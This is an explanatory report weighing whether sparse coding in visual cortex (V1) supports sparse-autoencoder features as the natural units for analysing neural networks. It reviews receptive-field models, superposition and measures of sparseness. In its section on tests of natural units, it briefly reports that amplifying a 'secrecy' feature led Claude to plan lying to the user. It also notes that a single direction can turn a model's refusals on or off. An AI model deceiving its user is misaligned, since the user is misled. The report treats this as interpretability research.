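# Does evidence from visual cortex support sparse features as the natural unit of neural network analysis?

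## The argument from visual cortex and the terms it uses

Sparse coding is the theory that the brain represents each sensory input using only a few elements from a large stock. In the 1990s neuroscientists used it to explain how neurons behave in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Since 2023 many researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks, have used the same mathematics to break a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. They call these parts features.

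Because the mathematics is shared, if sparse elements are the right units for describing V1, they may also be the right units for describing a language model. The strength of this inference depends on what happens in V1 and on how much a cortical neuron has in common with a feature in a network.

### Neurons in V1

V1 lies at the back of the brain and receives signals from the retina through a relay in the thalamus. Each V1 neuron responds only to certain patterns of light in one small part of the visual field. The place and the pattern together make up the neuron's receptive field. The term is older than the study of V1. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* credits it to Sherrington, who used it for the area of the body surface where a stimulus could cause a reflex, and Hartline later extended it to light falling on the retina.

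In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered V1 neurons that prefer bars and edges at a particular orientation. The ones they named simple cells have some regions where light raises the firing rate and others where it lowers it. A simple cell roughly adds up the contributions of these regions, which cancel under even lighting, so it works much like a template laid over a patch of the image. Complex cells also prefer an orientation but depend less on exactly where the edge falls. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) points out that many V1 neurons respond strongly only if the line or grating also has the right width and depth, and perhaps the right colour or length. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to reconstruct natural images from few active elements, and the elements it learned resembled the receptive fields of simple cells.

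### Units, activation vectors and superposition

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements. Researchers often call these elements neurons too, but here "unit" means the artificial kind and "neuron" the biological kind. A layer's activation vector is the list of its units' outputs for a given input. For a layer of 4,000 units, this vector is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units.

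Early interpretability work examined units one at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, describes this as homage to the "neuron doctrine", the view that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. The approach proved difficult because many units respond to unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a unit that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such a unit is called polysemantic, and its activity alone does not show which of the three is in the picture. The review adds that neuroscientists have also found neurons with mixed responses.

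*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that if a network has to represent more independent concepts than it has units, it cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent them all by letting the directions overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, and superposition means representing more features than there are units.

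For example, a layer with two units can represent three features by assigning them directions 120 degrees apart in the plane. When one feature is present, projecting the activation vector onto the three directions gives 1 for that feature and −½ for the other two, so ignoring negative values identifies the right feature. This rule still works when two features are present, although each gives only ½. When all three are present, the directions cancel. The activation vector is then zero, just as it would be if no features were present, so superposition is useful only if few features occur together.

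Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) found some direct signs of such addition in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They gave a vision model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, and the activation vectors for the elephant and the ball added up to roughly the vector for the picture of both. But polysemantic units by themselves are weak evidence of superposition. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, not an established fact, and cite a demonstration that units can become polysemantic even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own.

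### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

If activation vectors are sums of a few overlapping directions, an algorithm might recover the directions from the sums. The learned set of directions is a dictionary, and each direction in it is an atom. The usual tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activation vectors of a larger one. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as

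$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is atom number $i$, scaled to length one, $f_i(x)$ is how active that atom is, and $b$ is a constant offset. The SAE computes each $f_i(x)$ as a weighted sum of the units' outputs and sets it to zero if the sum is negative. Training then minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)$$

over many inputs. The first term punishes errors in rebuilding $x$. The second charges for every bit of activity, at a price $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, and so pushes most of the $f_i(x)$ to zero. An atom together with its activation is an SAE feature.

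In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The largest SAE had about 34 million atoms, but roughly 65% of them never activated over a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 atoms were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One atom responded to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

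Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a reason to think that such recovery is possible. Klindt and colleagues explain that if at most $K$ of $N$ possible features are active at once, the number of units has to exceed something on the order of $K\log(N/K)$. For 10 active features out of 10,000, that is about 70 units, up to a constant factor. The result assumes that the directions are known, but a dictionary learner has to find those as well.

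### Sparse codes, grandmother cells and dense codes

A sparse code falls between a local code and a dense distributed code, and people easily confuse it with both. In a local code, each item has its own unit, just as each letter on a computer keyboard has its own key. In a dense distributed code, about half of all units are active for any item, and only the whole pattern identifies it. Földiák's example is ASCII, the binary code that computers use for characters. The table compares the three codes for 100 units that are either on or off, using five active units as the example of a sparse code. The last column follows Földiák.

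| Code | Units active per item | Distinct patterns | Items the code can carry at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 100 | unlimited |
| Sparse | 5 | about 75 million | several |
| Dense | about 50 | about 10³⁰ | one |

With a local code, what the system learns about one item doesn't carry over to any other, however similar. A dense code has far more capacity than any animal could use in a lifetime, but decoding it may require another multilayer network, and two superimposed patterns become hard to tell apart. A sparse code keeps much of that capacity, and a single layer can often decode it.

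The most famous example of a local code is the grandmother cell, an imagined neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. The idea began as a joke, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). Interest in it revived when researchers recorded from the medial temporal lobe of human patients, a region involved in memory and far from V1. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that responsive neurons there reacted on average to 1–3% of the pictures shown, and describes one that fired 45% of its spikes in a session in response to a picture of Stonehenge. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led the recordings, does not regard these neurons as grandmother cells in the original sense, according to *The Value of Failure in Science*. He interprets them as evidence of sparse coding,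 in which a small group of neurons represents each concept.

SAE features somewhat blur the distinction between local and distributed codes. A single atom for the Golden Gate Bridge closely resembles a grandmother cell, but a whole sentence still takes many atoms to represent. Földiák similarly observes that a code can be local for the parts of a scene and distributed for the scene as a whole.

He also points out that sparseness does not make the elements of a code meaningful. A code that assigns each item a few randomly chosen units can be as sparse as one in which each unit stands for a real property of the item. The random code can identify which item is present, but it cannot show whether two items are alike, or in what way, and it is no help with a new item.

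### What interpretability authors take from neuroscience

Writers on interpretability often mention the brain, but their arguments depend on it less than a casual reader might suppose. Much of what they cite is the history of their methods. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that SAEs share their basic mathematical template with classical sparse coding, with network activations in place of images. Barez and colleagues trace the ideas from Horace Barlow's 1961 proposals through Olshausen and Field to the present, and remark on the "surprising alignment" between the learned image elements and V1 cells. Their claim that SAEs are built directly on this work concerns the method's origin.

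Other papers use the brain as motivation. According to *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025), grandmother cells and Jennifer Aniston neurons inspired the earliest interpretability work. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* opens with the question of how the human brain stores information, then turns to artificial networks, whose behaviour it calls analogous.

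Authors justify SAEs by appealing to hypotheses about networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives superposition as the core motivation. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) justify SAEs by the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions. Templeton and colleagues appeal to both hypotheses, but concede that the theory, though useful, "still isn't that tested".

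Klindt and colleagues come closest to treating brains and artificial networks as one subject. They think their framework bears on the old dispute over whether single neurons or whole populations encode information. But their case rests on theorems and mostly on results from artificial networks, and they leave open why population codes seem common in motor control and rarer in visual areas. By contrast, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a group that spans neuroscience and AI, list the idea that features are the fundamental unit of analysis among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks. They warn that neuroscientists have often found the activity of individual neurons insufficient for understanding what a system computes.

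### The argument in five premises

None of these works offers V1 as proof that sparse features are the right units. For V1 to count as evidence, the analogy needs an argument behind it, and a reconstruction of that argument takes five premises:

1. Sparse coding explains the receptive fields of V1 neurons.
2. Activity in V1 is sparse, as the theory needs it to be.
3. Sparse elements, rather than the shape of the whole population's response, are what V1's code consists of.
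4. A model that predicts V1 responses shares V1's units.
5. What holds for neurons in V1 carries over to directions in artificial networks.

The conclusion is that sparse features are the natural units for analysing an artificial network. Evidence from V1 supports this conclusion only if every premise holds. If one fails, SAE features might still be the right units, but the case for them would have to come from the networks themselves.

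The second premise is ambiguous between two kinds of sparseness. Lifetime sparseness measures how few stimuli strongly drive one neuron, and population sparseness measures how few neurons one stimulus strongly drives. A code can have one without the other. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, imagine a code whose elements are perfectly correlated. Each element could be silent most of the time, but whenever one was active, all would be.

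The third premise is needed because the first two could both be true even if the sparse elements were incidental. A rival view holds that population geometry is what matters, meaning the distances and shapes formed by the responses to many stimuli, and that single neurons are merely convenient to record from. The fourth premise covers the inference that a model's parts are real because the model predicts well, which is risky whenever two models with different parts predict equally well.

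The fifth premise requires the largest inference. Templeton and colleagues note in passing that the roles have changed. In the original work, the sparse elements modelled the neurons, and natural images were the data. In an SAE, the units' activity is the data, and the algorithm infers the sparse elements from it. The counterpart of a V1 neuron is therefore an atom, not a unit. Researchers can find a neuron with an electrode without relying on the theory, but they find an atom through a fitting procedure that already assumes sparseness.

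### Four tests of a natural unit

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* asks how best to carve a network "at its joints". In this report, a unit of analysis is natural if it meets four conditions: it describes the data compactly; it is unique, meaning that another training run or another method finds the same unit; later stages of the system use it; and changing it changes behaviour predictably.

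The list deliberately omits being easy for people to understand. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts that humans have no description for. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular atoms and few active atoms per input do not guarantee that an SAE will find concepts people would recognise, even when all three are present.

Any measure of economy has to include the size of the dictionary. In the limit of a very large dictionary, every data point gets its own atom, so each description is one entry long and explains nothing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* raises this limiting case and suggests that description length, the total information needed to specify the data, may be a better target than sparseness.

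Klindt and colleagues explain that in theory, under the right conditions, sparse coding recovers a unique set of true features up to their order and scale. But these conditions can fail, and *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Klindt and colleagues also acknowledge that features extracted from different models do not always match, and suspect that the SAE's simple encoder may be part of the reason.

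It is hard to establish that a later stage reads the particular elements of a sparse code. If the later stage can compute an output as a weighted sum of those elements, then, by an argument in Foldiak and Endres, a different weighted sum gives the same output from any invertible linear transformation of them, even if the result is not sparse. A researcher who decodes "edge at 45 degrees" or "Golden Gate Bridge" from a population has therefore shown that the information is there. Showing which elements the system itself uses also requires evidence about what the later stages respond to.

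Some of that evidence comes from intervention, and Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it. When Templeton and colleagues set the activation of an atom for secrecy to five times its usual maximum, Claude's scratchpad contained a plan to lie to the user. Even a clear result of this kind leaves doubt about whether the atom is the right unit. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single direction that can make a language model refuse requests or stop refusing them. The model may still represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

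## Why learning a sparse code produces receptive fields like those in V1

The first premise, that sparse coding explains the receptive fields of V1 neurons, began with a computer model that contained no anatomy. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) trained the model to preserve the information in photographs of nature while using few active elements. The receptive fields of simple cells are localized (small), oriented, and bandpass, meaning that each cell responds best to detail of a certain coarseness. Earlier learning algorithms had failed to produce a full set of filters with all three properties.

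### The model step by step

The model describes a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns:

$$I(x,y)\approx\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

$I(x,y)$ is the brightness at each pixel, $\phi_i$ is pattern number $i$, and $a_i$ is its coefficient, which may be negative. Olshausen and Field call the patterns basis functions. They are the atoms of the dictionary, and each coefficient stands for the response of one V1 neuron. The coefficients change with every patch, whereas the atoms change slowly, through learning. Both kinds of change reduce the same cost:

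$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

Like the loss used to train an SAE, this function adds a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$, to the squared reconstruction error. The constant $\sigma$ sets the scale of the coefficients. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, $|u|$, $\log(1+u^2)$ and $-e^{-u^2}$, and got similar results with each. For the same total squared activity, all three are lower when the activity is concentrated in a few coefficients than when it is spread out. For example, with $\sigma=1$, the second penalty is $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, for two coefficients of 1, but only $\log 3$, or about 1.10, for one coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$ and one of 0.

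For each new patch, the algorithm holds the atoms fixed and lets the coefficients settle according to

$$\dot a_i=b_i-\sum_j C_{ij}a_j-\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $b_i$ measures how well atom $i$ matches the patch and $C_{ij}$ measures how much atoms $i$ and $j$ overlap. A good match pushes a coefficient up. Active atoms that overlap with it push it down, because they already account for part of the same pattern, and the penalty pulls it towards zero. The coefficients therefore compete to describe the patch.

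Once they have settled, whatever the reconstruction $\hat I$ misses drives the learning. Each atom changes by

$$\Delta\phi_i=\eta\,\big\langle a_i\,(I-\hat I)\big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and the angle brackets denote an average over many patches. If an atom was active while the reconstruction missed something, the update adds a little of the missing pattern to that atom. Olshausen and Field also kept adjusting the size of each atom so that all coefficients had the same variance. Without this, ever larger atoms with ever smaller coefficients would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser.

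### Explaining away

Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, illustrate the competition with a system of one input and two units, in which

$$y=x_1+1.3\,x_2$$

plus some noise. If $y=2$, infinitely many pairs of values fit. Two of them need only one active unit: $x_1=2$ with $x_2=0$, and $x_1=0$ with $x_2\approx1.54$. A sparse prior, which is the assumption that values are usually near zero and occasionally large, makes the values around these two solutions the most probable. Once the first unit has accounted for the input, the second has nothing left to account for. This is called explaining away: evidence for one cause weakens the case for another.

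If two units computed their activations independently, the first would reach 2 and the second 1.54, and together they would incorrectly reconstruct the input as 4. In the network that Berkes and colleagues derived from the sparse coding model, connections between the units prevent this. In their version trained on natural images, weakening these connections made the activity less sparse. A standard SAE lacks such connections and computes each activation separately.

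Explaining away also means that a unit's response depends on more than how well its own atom fits the image. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field studied this effect in dictionaries that have more atoms than the input has effective dimensions, so that some atoms must overlap. Sparse inference uses only the atoms needed to represent a given image, which makes the responses a nonlinear function of the image. Olshausen and Field suggested that this could explain the mild nonlinearities of real simple cells, and noted that it predicts how neurons should interact when an animal views natural scenes.

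### What the model learned from photographs

The training patches came from ten 512-by-512-pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. Natural images vary far more at coarse scales than at fine ones, so on the raw photographs the squared error would mostly have measured how well the model reconstructed broad areas of light and dark. Olshausen and Field therefore filtered the photographs to even out the variation across scales, a step called whitening, and also removed the finest detail. They started with 192 random atoms, each 16 by 16 pixels, and updated them after every 100 patches. The atoms stabilised after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

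Almost all the learned atoms were localized, oriented and selective for scale, like the receptive fields of simple cells. Olshausen and Field then mapped each unit's receptive field with small spots, much as a physiologist would map a neuron's, and found that the fields closely resembled the atoms. But the fields were too narrowly tuned and too short for their width. The atoms had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, a factor of about 2.1 in spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5 octaves, a factor of 2.8, for simple cells. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

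Training also made the code sparser. The kurtosis of the coefficients, which is high when most values are close to zero and a few are very large, was 7.0 with the random atoms and 20 with the learned ones. Their entropy fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. Because the penalty was the same in both cases, the increase in sparsity came from the learned atoms. The penalty alone had already made the coefficients fairly sparse. The remaining error was 10% of the variance of the images.

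Principal component analysis, an older method, does not produce such filters. It finds orthogonal patterns that capture as much variance as possible. When Olshausen and Field applied it to natural images, the patterns spread across the whole patch and few resembled any known receptive field. They got components that looked the same when they used noise that had no edges but varied as much at each scale as natural images do. This is because principal components depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels, while an edge is a relation among many pixels.

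### Later successes

The match to measured receptive fields improved over the next fifteen years. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, credit a network by Rehn and Sommer with the first quantitative agreement. That network limits the number of active units rather than their total activity, and it learns small unoriented spots, long edge detectors and the usual oriented filters. But it was unclear how cortex could run this algorithm or the original one, since each connection would need information about the receptive fields of many other neurons.

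Zylberberg and colleagues addressed this with SAILnet, a network of 1,536 spiking units in which every change depends only on information available at the connection or unit being changed. Connections from the image strengthen when input and output are active together. Inhibitory connections adjust until the units' activities are uncorrelated, and each unit adjusts its threshold to keep its average firing rate low. To compare receptive field shapes, they fitted Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out with distance from a centre, to 299 of SAILnet's fields and 116 from macaque V1. They excluded another 134 macaque fields because the fitting procedure did not converge. SAILnet's shapes covered the whole range of shapes among the fitted macaque fields.

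Sparse coding models reproduce the range of receptive field shapes in V1 more easily than the proportions. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, note that macaques, ferrets and mice have many simple cells with round, "globular" receptive fields, while most sparse coding models produce few. They suspect this is because the models add atoms together, whereas objects in a scene hide one another and their brightnesses don't add. When they let the strongest atom at each pixel determine the brightness there, the share of globular fields rose sharply and came close to the share in animals. This held in all their control experiments. However, they concede that models that add atoms can also produce many globular fields with a suitable sparsity and dictionary size.

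Sparse coding also accounts for responses that no fixed filter could produce. Some V1 neurons respond less to a bar once it extends beyond their receptive field, although light outside the field alone has little effect. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, reproduced this and several similar effects by repeating physiologists' experiments on 72 units of a sparse coding network. The cause is explaining away. One unit's atom best describes a short bar, but other atoms describe a long bar better, and their units suppress the first. As in cats, many units in the network showed little suppression and a few showed a lot.

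Zhu and Rozell used one set of parameters for all their main results, which makes the agreement more impressive than if they had fitted each effect separately. But some laboratories have found strong suppression in far more cells, and the model could also reproduce those results with parameters that make the code sparser. Because the model can fit both of these conflicting sets of measurements, its fit to either one is weaker evidence for it.

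Experiments on animals raised with abnormal vision also test the theory, because they change the input to the developing cortex. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) modelled six such rearing conditions in cats by altering the training images to imitate what the animals saw.

| Visual experience | Main change in the cats' V1 |
|---|---|
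| Both eyes see mostly one orientation | More neurons prefer that orientation, and more respond to both eyes |
| One eye sees horizontal lines, the other vertical | Each eye's neurons favour the orientation it saw, and fewer respond to both eyes |
| One eye stays covered | Most neurons respond only to the open eye |
| The cover alternates between the eyes | Each eye drives about half the neurons, and few respond to both |
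| One eye is covered, with brief periods of normal vision | Both eyes drive neurons about equally, but few neurons respond to both |
| The eyes point in different directions | Neurons prefer the normal range of orientations, but few respond to both eyes |

Hunt and colleagues used three algorithms so that their result would not depend on the details of one. Two were statistical models related to sparse coding, and the third was k-means clustering, which sorts image patches into groups of similar ones. All three reproduced the main changes in all six conditions. Hunt and colleagues regard this as evidence for a general principle of sparsity, but it also means that we cannot tell from the data which of the three, if any, resembles what cortex does.

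### Many learning rules, one kind of filter

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, explain why such different algorithms agree. Their starting point is Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Let $x$ be the input to a neuron and $w$ the strengths of its connections, so that its total input is $w\cdot x$. A broad family of learning rules then has the form

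$$\Delta w\propto x\,f(w\cdot x)$$

The function $f$ combines two curves, one for how a neuron's firing grows with its input and one for how the change in a connection depends on that firing. Brito and Gerstner show that sparse coding with a single unit belongs to this family, with the sparseness penalty determining the first curve. The family also includes independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for projections of the data that deviate most from a bell curve, and models built from measurements of real neurons and synapses.

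All these rules carry out what statisticians call projection pursuit. A projection here is the number $w\cdot x$ that a filter $w$ outputs for an image $x$. If $F$ is the function whose slope is $f$, the Hebbian rule moves $w$ in the direction that raises the average of $F(w\cdot x)$ fastest. When the overall strength of the connections is fixed, the rule is a search for the filter with the highest average $F(w\cdot x)$.

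On whitened images, all filters of the same overall strength give outputs with the same variance, so filters can differ in $F$ only through the shape of their output distributions. In the simplest case, $f(u)=u^3$, so $F(u)=u^4/4$ and the best filter is the one whose outputs have the highest kurtosis. On natural images, that filter is a small oriented edge detector. Its outputs have a heavy-tailed distribution because most patches have no matching edge in the right place and give an output near zero, while a few give a very large one.

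If $f(u)=u$, by contrast, $F(u)=u^2/2$, whose average is the same for every filter, and the rule learns nothing in particular.

Brito and Gerstner compared several candidate filters under five choices of $f$ taken from existing models. The localized edge detector scored highest under all five. They then trained neurons with ten functions, and seven of them produced localized, oriented filters. The exceptions were the linear function and two symmetric ones, which produced localized filters without an orientation.

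Natural images alone are not enough to make a rule learn edge detectors. Brito and Gerstner reversed the sign of each function and trained again on the same images. Training with $-f$ minimises the average $F$, which favours the filters with the lightest tails. The seven functions that had produced edge detectors now produced random-looking patterns. But the requirement on the rule is weak, because when a function is unsuitable, its negative generally works, so about half of all functions are suitable.

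Their experiments also show that the filters depend on little of the sparse coding theory. A single neuron learned an edge detector, even though one neuron can't form an overcomplete code and has no others to compete with. Its firing didn't need to be sparse either. Competition made the filters more varied, so that when 50 or 1,000 neurons inhibited one another, their filters covered different positions, orientations and sizes.

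This result depends on thorough whitening. When Brito and Gerstner used the filter from the original sparse coding studies, which leaves some correlations in the images, small networks learned broad patterns like principal components. Localized filters appeared only in an overcomplete network of 1,000 neurons, where competition pushed neurons away from the broad patterns. Real input to V1 is probably not perfectly white, so overcompleteness may matter more in the brain than it did in their simulations with thoroughly whitened images.

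Network size and preprocessing also affected filter shapes more than the choice of $f$ did. This weakens the evidence from detailed shape comparisons, such as those for SAILnet, because a better fit may come from choices unrelated to sparseness. Bornschein and colleagues likewise found that a different preprocessing step changed both the share of globular fields and the shapes of the others.

### Oriented filters in networks with no sparseness penalty

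Artificial networks trained to name the objects in photographs also learn oriented filters. These are usually convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first layer nearly always learns Gabor-like filters and blobs of colour, whether the network is trained to classify images, model their statistics or learn a sparse code. It adds that researchers who find anything else tend to suspect a bug.

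The task doesn't seem to require these filters. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured how strongly the first layer responds to each level of detail. This profile was almost the same when they trained networks on random labels, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. Modern networks also performed about as well when Chowers and Weiss froze random filters in the first layer and trained only the rest.

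Chowers and Weiss trace the profile mostly to correlations between pairs of pixels. This doesn't rule out a role for sparse structure, because their measure would give the same result for a set of edge detectors and for a set of mixtures of those detectors with no clear location or orientation. Pairwise correlations can therefore explain which level of detail the filters respond to, but not why they look like edges.

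Simpler experiments suggest that the missing factor is structure beyond pairwise correlations. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), Ingrosso and Goldt used networks in which every unit connects to the whole input, because convolutional filters are already small by design. The units learned localized receptive fields from artificial images with sharp boundaries, but not from Gaussian noise with the same pairwise correlations. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) describes localized fields in fully connected networks whose weakest connections were repeatedly removed. Neither experiment used a penalty on activity.

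### Images or brains

A defender of sparse coding can reply that all these methods succeed for the same reason. Edge detectors give heavy-tailed outputs on natural images, every successful Hebbian rule favors heavy-tailed outputs, and a sparse code is one whose outputs are heavy-tailed. On this view, the other rules are forms of sparse coding. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) found some support for extending the argument to trained networks. In three convolutional networks, the kurtosis of the first layer's outputs started near the value for a bell curve and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, as the Gabor-like filters formed.

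That coincidence in time does not show that the networks learned edges because the outputs have heavy tails. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, give a reason for doubt. They trained small networks to distinguish inputs with short-range correlations from inputs with long-range ones, and derived when a unit's receptive field becomes localized. It did so when individual pixel values had light tails, for example when each pixel was either −1 or +1. With heavy-tailed pixels, the field became a wave across the whole input, although ICA still learned localized fields from such data.

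A filter that covers only a few two-valued pixels has light-tailed outputs, so a search for heavy tails cannot have made the fields in this model localized. The model is simple and its units have no preferred orientation, so it may not describe what happens with photographs. But it shows that a network can learn localized filters without searching for heavy tails, so "heavy tails" is too narrow a description of what all the successful methods exploit. It is safer to say that they all exploit structure that pairwise correlations miss.

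With that correction, the reply supports the claim that natural images contain localized, oriented elements, which many methods can find. Olshausen and Field came close to saying this in 1996, when they wrote that their result "simply reflects" such structure. They also tested their algorithm on artificial images made from a few active pixels, a few gratings or a few Gabor patterns. Each time it recovered the elements they had used, including gratings that filled the whole patch, so the algorithm has no built-in preference for edges.

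Images have sparse structure that an algorithm can find, but a sum of independent atoms does not fully describe how they are put together. Brito and Gerstner cite work in which sparse coding models did not generate realistic new image patches and, on some measures, hardly improved on simpler models.

The resemblance between atoms and receptive fields is weak evidence that the brain uses sparse coding, because many other procedures produce it. The rearing experiments show that visual experience shapes V1 and that the outcome depends on the statistics of the input. But they don't favor sparse coding over other methods, because k-means reproduced the results of all six conditions. When Brito and Gerstner simulated misaligned eyes, their Hebbian rule also learned monocular filters. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that learning from images doesn't explain everything, since some receptive-field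 structure exists before an animal's eyes open, and much of it develops even in animals raised in the dark.

Hunt and colleagues propose showing young animals noise that is sparser than natural scenes. Their models predict that the animals would develop highly localized receptive fields quite unlike normal ones. By Brito and Gerstner's argument, finding such fields would support the whole family of learning rules that select for heavy-tailed distributions, not sparse coding in particular.

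The effects that Zhu and Rozell reproduced are better evidence about the brain, because they depend on competition between units and not only on the shapes of the filters. But even these effects are not unique to sparse coding, since Zhu and Rozell acknowledge that an earlier model with a different objective had produced nearly all of them. Sparse coding is therefore sufficient to explain V1's receptive fields, but so are many other accounts, and the first premise holds only in this weaker sense.

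The weaker sense leaves out population sparseness. A filter with heavy-tailed outputs gives a neuron high lifetime sparseness, but the filter's shape carries almost no information about how many other neurons respond to the same image. Evidence for population sparseness has to come from recordings of V1 activity.

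## How sparse the activity of visual cortex is

The second premise is that activity in V1 is sparse in the way that sparse coding requires. Published results are hard to reconcile, partly because researchers measured sparseness in different ways. In one study, only about 0.5% of neurons responded strongly to a typical image. Another study classified about 70% of neurons as non-sparse.

### Lifetime, population and activity sparseness

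Many studies use a formula that Treves and Rolls introduced in 1991. For $N$ responses $r_1,\dots,r_N$, Berkes and colleagues write it as

$$TR=\frac{1-\dfrac{\left(\sum_i |r_i|/N\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2/N}}{1-1/N}$$

The numerator compares the square of the average response with the average of the squared responses. If all responses are equal, the two are equal and $TR$ is 0. If a single response accounts for all the activity, $TR$ is 1. The formula gives lifetime sparseness when the $r_i$ are one neuron's responses to different images, and population sparseness when they are different neurons' responses to the same image.

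If a neuron's responses to four images are 8, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 2 and their average square is 16, so $TR=(1-4/16)/(3/4)=1$. Responses of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same average, but their average square is only 4, so $TR=0$. If the first neuron also fires at a steady baseline of 2, its responses become 10, 2, 2 and 2, and $TR$ falls to $(1-16/28)/(3/4)$, or about 0.57. The neuron now counts as much less sparse, even though each image adds as much to its firing as before. Doubling all the responses would leave $TR$ unchanged.

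Over many responses, an exponential distribution, in which weak responses are common and stronger ones steadily rarer, gives a $TR$ of 0.5. Values above this benchmark indicate a heavier tail than the exponential's.

Activity sparseness is a simpler measure of how few neurons respond at one moment. It is $1-n/N$, where $n$ is the number of the $N$ neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold. If one neuron in four exceeds the threshold, activity sparseness is 0.75. Adding a baseline to every neuron's activity doesn't change this value if the threshold rises by the same amount. But the measure ignores how strong the responses are, and raising the threshold alone either increases the measured sparseness or leaves it unchanged.

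For most of this subject's history, researchers recorded from one neuron or a few at a time, so they could measure only lifetime sparseness and had to infer population sparseness from it. Berkes and colleagues point out that average lifetime sparseness and average population sparseness are the same if neurons respond independently. Real neurons don't respond independently, so the inference can fail.

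### Rare firing, selectivity and optimisation

"V1 is sparse" can mean that its neurons fire rarely, that they are selective, or that cortex has optimised its code for sparseness. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as evidence for another.

Sachdev, Krause and Mazer (2012), in *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices*, warn that sparse activity is different from sparse coding. Researchers who study touch often call a neuron sparse because its average firing rate is low, sometimes even when there is no stimulus. But two neurons with similarly low average rates can differ completely in lifetime sparseness. A neuron that fires once per second whatever the animal sees has a lifetime sparseness of 0, while one that fires 80 times per second for one image in a hundred and never for the others averages 0.8 times per second and has a lifetime sparseness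 of 1.

A neuron with an edge-shaped receptive field responds strongly to few natural images, however it came to have that receptive field, so its selectivity does not show that the cortex is optimised for sparseness. Berkes and colleagues also argue that a sparseness value means little without a comparison, because no theory predicts how high it must be in V1. They therefore changed the conditions and tested whether sparseness moved in the direction expected of an optimised code.

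### Recordings from V1

Natural scenes fill the visual field, but physiologists have often tested V1 neurons with only a small patch on a blank screen. In a study published in 2000, Vinje and Gallant recorded from awake macaques using naturalistic stimuli that covered both the receptive field and the region around it. According to Sachdev and colleagues, stimuli in the surrounding region changed a neuron's response to stimuli inside the receptive field, with the net effect of making responses sparser.

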